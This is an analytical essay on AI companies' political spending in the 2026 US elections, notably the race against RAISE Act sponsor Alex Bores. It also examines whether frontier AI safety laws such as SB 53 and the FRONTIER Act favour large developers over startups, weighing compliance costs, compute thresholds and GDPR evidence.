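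A company president's gift is still some evidence about the company, since he helps to run it and will gain if his candidates help it. Brockman separately gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in September 2025, almost a quarter of what it raised in the second half of that year. He explained that he supports "policies that advance American innovation" (Schouten, 2026, *Trump’s super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*). Trump signed his order against state AI laws three months after the gift, but he had been friendly to the industry before it, so the timing doesn't show that the gift influenced him.

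Andreessen and Horowitz also gave as individuals. The distinction between personal and company donations matters less for them because they founded and lead Andreessen Horowitz, which had been making the same case against state laws in letters and articles since 2024.

At Anthropic, most of the money came from the company itself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own, and that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's gift on elections. Accounts that say Anthropic paid for campaign advertisements are therefore too simple. However, the condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because a group that covers its policy work with Anthropic's money can use other donors' money for elections.

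Meta has committed more company money than Anthropic but attracted less attention for it. It announced $45 million for a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for another in California, both aimed at state elections. Meta and Google have also backed another committee focused on California's legislature. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft mostly use traditional corporate PACs, which give limited sums to both parties.

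The $65 million is an announced budget. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an unsigned tracker, reports that two committees linked to Meta had spent only $1.6 million by early March. But the choice of state races suggests an interest in shaping regulation, because the states are where lawmakers have passed binding rules. Meta had publicly called SB 53 a positive step, yet a company satisfied with such laws would have little reason to budget $65 million to influence who writes the next ones. Meta also has a stake in state laws on social media and children, however, and memos on how the committees choose candidates would show how much AI safety bills matter.

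### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He had just entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in the middle of Manhattan. An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First defended him, and the primary became the most expensive contest of the year for both networks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026.

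Published sums for the race differ widely, mostly because they stop at different dates. Shortly before the vote, Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* put the money spent against Bores at $5.7 million, and a newsletter by White put it at $6.3 million. Stan's final figure is just over $8.1 million. That matches Citation Needed's July tally of FEC filings, which showed that Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Democrats, about a third of its independent expenditures up to then, and nothing opposing Republicans.

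Estimates of Public First's spending for Bores differ. Bloomberg and Stan both put it at about $15 million, which would bring the total for Public First and Leading the Future to $23 million. Sledge's analysis of FEC records gives a total of $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. The $1.8 million difference may be spending that the group counts but the FEC doesn't classify as an independent expenditure. Or some counts may have included the nearly $2 million that a separate super PAC, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent for Bores. Bores lost, although his allies outspent Leading the Future by well over three to two on any of these figures.

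Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the $8 million in spending, so it may have had an effect. But Leading the Future didn't get a friendlier member of Congress from the district, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

White told NPR that one junior congressman would matter little to AI policy, and that the networks aimed to send a message to other candidates. If so, the test is whether politicians elsewhere avoided the subject or dropped a bill. That is hard to observe, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. The public reaction, which is easier to see, went against the donors. Brockman withdrew his second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the venture capitalist who had opposed the RAISE Act, said through a spokesperson in October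 that he wouldn't give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. Public First backed 17, and ten won. Leading the Future's higher win rate, 85% against 59%, mostly reflects its choice of races. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in seats its candidates were sure to win. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

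Leading the Future did badly in competitive seats. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a state that Republicans almost always win. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Bloomberg put the network's spending on Graham at $4.1 million, and Stan put it at $4.8 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives a figure of $2 million, which covers only American Mission, one of the network's committees. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost.

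Democrats had a very good year, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements, so the losses aren't evidence that AI money hurts a candidate. Public First also spent $960,000 in the Alabama primary on a Republican, Rhett Marques, who then lost. Still, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which may explain why the networks preferred safe seats to close ones.

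In a widely quoted result, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and had spent $74.7 million on those nine. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. Much of the remaining seventh, roughly, was cryptocurrency money too.

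Public First's best results were the elections of two state legislators who had worked on AI laws. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act, unseated a Republican congressman in a competitive district, where the network had spent $600,000 against the incumbent. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a House seat with the network's help, though he was already a prominent state senator and may not have needed it. Bores, who also wrote a frontier AI law, had lost his race, but Wiener will now help decide whether federal law overrides SB 53.

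### Why a win rate does not measure influence

A group can raise its win rate by giving to candidates who would win anyway. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and argues that it serves to reward loyalty and make the group look powerful. The crypto industry used it in 2024. White examined 39 candidates endorsed by one group, and 27 of them had at least a 90% chance of winning.

Comparing groups by dollars doesn't solve the problem. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that only 44% of outside money in decided general election races backed the winner, even though the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. Groups that spend in close races will often lose, and some of the money in other races goes to candidates who are already expected to win.

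What the winners do in office matters more. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, said after the election that he wanted "federal guardrails". Byron Donalds, who won in Florida after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Jimmy Panetta of California, who had nearly $600,000 in support, gave a statement closer to the donors' views. All three may have held their opinions before the network supported them.

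Leading the Future can succeed without changing many minds, because blocking a bill takes less support than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Public First needs a House majority, 60 senators and the president's signature to pass a bill, while Leading the Future needs only one of those to fail. If the next Congress passes no law on frontier AI, the donors will have got much of what they paid for, though gridlock might have produced the same result without their spending. Votes on the FRONTIER Act or amendments offered to it would be better evidence of influence than the November election results. Those votes would also test the view of Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, who expects members to fear voters more than super PACs.

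### What the split means for the capture charge

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, by the Campaign Legal Center (2026), treats the two networks as parts of one effort. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors and argues that they drown out everyone else. The argument has some merit, because both networks promote AI and neither represents voters who want fewer data centres or a halt to development. A debate funded by these donors would range mostly from light to moderate regulation, so they would be setting the agenda even if they detest each other.

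But the two capture charges concern what companies want from the law, and the donors are opponents on that question. Leading the Future fits the corrosive charge well. It spent a third of its early money attacking the sponsor of a safety law, and Build American AI urged Congress to adopt the White House's March framework, which sets a light federal standard. Hunt says the group supports a "smart national regulatory framework", but a group that wanted strong federal rules could have campaigned for the FRONTIER Act from July.

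At first sight the election also supplies what the entry-barrier charge had lacked, an incumbent paying to promote regulation while investors in startups pay to stop it. Two facts spoil the match. Brockman, whose company would profit from a barrier as much as Anthropic, put his money on the investors' side. And the law at the centre of the Bores race spares almost every startup, so Anthropic would have gained little protection from small rivals by defending its author. (Elon Musk, who runs a third incumbent, xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, but he has so many other interests in Washington that the sum can't be read as a position on AI.)

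Anthropic may have had other commercial reasons. White told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", which were both preparing to sell shares. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, and a public fight with OpenAI's president over regulation advertises that. Safety laws may also give it an edge over less careful competitors. Its own explanation in February was that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to opponents of regulation.

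Some of Anthropic's behaviour is hard to explain by profit alone. The laws it defended also bind Anthropic, and the White House it was opposing had already accused it of regulatory capture. A company interested only in money could have stayed quiet, as Google largely did, and let others take the risk. The size of the gifts is weaker evidence of other motives. Forty million dollars is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, but it is trivial for a company worth close to $1 trillion.

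Conviction and commercial interest probably both motivated Anthropic's funding of Public First Action. So far the two have favored the same policies, but they may soon conflict. Public First Action opposes a freeze on state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves open what counts as adequate. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. If Public First campaigns for a bill like that draft, Anthropic, its largest known donor, will have bought support for its own legislation. If it campaigns for the stricter November version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic keeps funding it, the evidence that Anthropic is acting from conviction will be much stronger.

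## Which firms the laws bind and what compliance costs

Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are Leading the Future's largest donors, has argued since 2024 that safety laws hurt startups and protect large companies. That claim could be true even if no large company had lobbied for the laws. Whether it is true depends on which firms a law covers, what compliance costs them, and how much of that cost reaches exempt firms.

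### Where each law draws the line

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power, spending and revenue to decide who must comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047, advises choosing the measure according to the law's purpose. A legislature can use headcount or revenue if it wants to shield startups, or a model's impact if it worries about large-scale harm.

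| Measure | Computing power | Spending | Revenue | Developers reached (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million to train the model | No test | None in 2024; one or two by mid-2025 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million on training in total | No test | One or two at the time |
| SB 53, SB 315 and the final RAISE Act (main duties) | Over 10^26 | No test | Over $500 million a year | About 4 to 11 by 2027 |
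| EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | Over 10^25 | No test | No test | About 12 by mid-2025; more now |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | At least $1 billion on AI in three years | Over $50 million in three years | About 4 to 11 by 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | At least $10 billion in three years | Over $5 billion in three years | A handful |

The estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, often by inferring the number of operations from a model's test scores. Twelve developers had made them, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 was clearly above 10^26, although Epoch guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also exceeded that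 level.

The numbers have grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The earlier list had almost three models per developer, which would imply about 11 developers, with a range of about 4 to 29. The lower half of that range seems more likely. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a guide to SB 315 from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says only a handful of models are now above the threshold. The revenue and spending tests may also exempt some of their developers from the main duties.

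The state laws count affiliates' revenue as part of a firm's own. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines affiliates as firms linked by control. A small laboratory that Google controlled would therefore count as large, but one in which Google held only a minority stake normally would not.

### The same cost for three companies

Suppose that any company, whatever its size, must spend $2 million a year to comply with a safety law. That pays for staff to write the safety framework and reports, for lawyers and for an outside audit. The figure is hypothetical, chosen to show how the burden changes with revenue.

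| Annual revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with a threshold of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% of revenue | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without a threshold, compliance takes a share of the startup's revenue 10,000 times the incumbent's, and the startup might well close. Critics of safety laws describe this situation. With the threshold, the startup pays nothing and the mid-sized developer has the heaviest burden, at 100 times the incumbent's share. If compliance cost $10 million instead, the mid-sized developer would pay 2% of its revenue and the incumbent 0.02%.

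The startup pays nothing in this example because it has not trained a frontier model. If it had, SB 53's light duties might cost it, say, $20,000 a year, or 0.4% of its revenue.

Revenue is also a misleading measure of how heavily compliance would burden a startup that trains such a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at around $100 million. A company with $5 million in revenue would need investors' money to pay for that, and $2 million for compliance would add 2% to the bill. Training costs are a much higher barrier than any of these laws. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the high fixed cost of training and the low cost of serving each extra customer push the most advanced models towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply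 more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, on which the American laws impose few duties or none.

### Published estimates of the cost

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern the EU's AI Act, and there seem to be no comparable figures for the American frontier laws. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates that recur in the literature. In 2021, Laurer and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that compliance could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. In 2024, Koh and colleagues estimated the cost at up to €400,000 for some types of system. The paper uses these figures to argue that companies will have to automate compliance. High costs strengthen that argument, so its selection of figures may lean high.

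The two figures would affect small firms differently. A charge of €400,000 is closer to a fixed cost, and it would take 8% of annual revenue from a company with €5 million in sales but only 0.08% from one with €500 million. A charge of 17% rises with the size of the project, so it wouldn't by itself favour large companies. On a $100 million training run, though, it would come to $17 million, or 3.4% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales.

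Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of the frontier laws. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, when the EU's draft had no duties for general-purpose models, so it can't include the cost of the later rules on systemic risk. Both figures are also upper limits, because a developer that already tests its models and publishes a safety framework, as most large ones do, has less new work to pay for.

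High costs also give companies a reason to look for ways around a law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues this about the EU Act, and adds that the heavy fines encourage companies to comply with its letter while avoiding as much of its substance as possible. A developer can, for example, avoid a law's compute threshold by training a model just below it. This would be easier for a company behind the frontier than for an incumbent, which would probably fall behind its rivals if it kept its training runs below 10^26 operations.

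### Europe's privacy law as a precedent

The closest precedent with measured effects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

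Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of how apps enter the market and attract users implied that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Many of the apps that left may have had few users, but it is hard to know in advance which new apps will succeed, so the apps that never entered could have included successful ones.

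Other studies found smaller average effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Frey and Presidente, who found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, and Demirer and colleagues, who found that firms stored 26% less data but that their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. A law that costs the typical firm little may still drive out the smallest ones, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers the unequal burden on small firms the more robust finding.

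These studies are good evidence that a law covering everyone, as in the first column of the worked example, can hurt small firms and increase concentration. They are much weaker evidence about the second column. Millions of businesses handle personal data, and the GDPR applies to a hobbyist's app as well as to Google, with only minor concessions for small organisations. SB 53 puts its main duties on perhaps a dozen companies, and very few businesses can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

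India's newer privacy law is a closer match because it reserves its heaviest duties for "significant" holders of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this the right structure, provided the government applies the label only to the largest companies. The Commission's power to designate models below the EU threshold raises a similar concern.

### Companies that grow past a threshold

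A firm that is exempt at first may not stay exempt. When EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 to apply heavier rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Mistral had no model that large. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large, released less than three months later, was slightly above the threshold and that its successor used about twice as many operations as the threshold. Mistral was therefore reasonable to fear that the heavier rules would apply to it, even though its chief executive had called the final Act manageable.

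More companies will cross these thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, compared with two in April 2025. It also forecasts that only about 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest one. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

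A threshold set relative to the largest model would avoid this, but a developer might not know before training whether the law would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors were training. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to consider whether developers can predict if they will be covered when it reviews the law's definitions each year from 2027. The department has been collecting public input for the review.

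The revenue test in the state laws answers much of the objection in the meantime, because $2 million is at most 0.4% of sales for any company above the threshold. Companies also get some warning, since SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue and the Illinois General Assembly gave newly large developers 90 days to hire an auditor.

The FRONTIER Act would be harder on a growing company. A company that just qualified as a large developer under the act would have about $17 million in annual revenue and $333 million in AI spending. Compliance costs of $2 million would equal 12% of its revenue but only 0.6% of its AI spending, most of which investors would fund.

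Lawmakers could also lower the thresholds. They wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Investors who fear that the rules will spread to their startups can cite those findings. But the legislature would have to pass that change, and it narrowed the law's coverage when it raised SB 53's revenue test.

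### Open models for startups to build on

Startups that build on open-weight models could suffer if large developers stopped releasing them. SB 1047's duty of care over modified copies gave those developers reason to hesitate, but the state laws that passed give them much less. SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, so a developer must publish a report on the model at the same time. But the developer has to describe its security practices only for "unreleased" weights, and it does not have to monitor or withdraw copies.

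The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, could have a larger effect. It gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A very large developer might also find it harder to satisfy its outside verifier about an open model than a closed one. But the verifier would have to weigh the model's benefits too, including the value of a free model to startups. Whether a company like Meta kept its best models private would largely depend on how verifiers weighed those benefits against the risks.

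There is little evidence yet about what developers do above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch's estimate, well below the threshold. Neither of the two models that Epoch placed above it in mid-2025 was open at the time.

A startup might also worry that adapting a very large open model would make it a frontier developer, because all the American laws count the computing power used in the original training together with that used in later fine-tuning. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering only a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, and the New York State Senate (2026) copied the phrase. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act leave it out, so under a hostile reading they could cover a startup that cheaply fine-tuned someone else's model, though the sponsors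 probably didn't intend that. Even under that reading, the startup would not have to pay for an audit, but under the FRONTIER Act it would have to publish risk assessments, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

### Duties passed on by contract

A covered company may try to push its duties onto smaller partners. In the GDPR study of vendors, customers dropped small vendors, and exempting those vendors might not have prevented that. A frontier developer could similarly prefer a large supplier of training data or testing services because it expected fewer compliance problems.

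Developers might add contract terms that require startups buying access to their models to keep records, report incidents quickly or pay for any legal claims their use causes. Unlike SB 1047, the Illinois law has no clause against shifting liability onto customers by contract.

But the state laws create few costs for developers to pass on to customers. Their duties mostly concern the developer's own framework and reports, which a customer cannot write for it. The laws also define an incident narrowly and set modest fines. Developers could be sued for negligence before these laws, so they already had a reason to protect themselves by contract. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen that reason, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

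The developers' terms of service would be the best evidence. If the developers tightened their terms on reporting and liability after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and cited the law as the reason, the critics would have a case even with a revenue threshold.

### Unequal costs among the large developers

The laws probably favour some large companies over others, including some without established safety teams. If they hurt competition, they most likely do so among companies with revenue of, say, $600 million, which are large enough to be covered but much smaller than the leaders.

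Illinois could widen the difference slightly. Each large developer must pay its "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law, but the text does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on size. If six developers split a cost of $3 million equally, each would pay $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.001% for one with $50 billion. The state could avoid this by charging in proportion to revenue.

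None of these sums is likely to determine which firms can compete at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's audits and outside verification could cost far more than $2 million, but the most expensive duties would apply only to developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Even $100 million a year would be about 3% of average annual AI spending for a developer at that threshold. Delay could hurt these developers more than the expense if a verifier's warning led the government to suspend a model while competitors kept selling theirs.

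Foreign developers may have the largest advantage. Crowell & Moring notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States, so a Chinese developer that ignored the law might pay nothing. This would hurt American incumbents much more than startups, which gives the incumbents a reason to oppose these laws.
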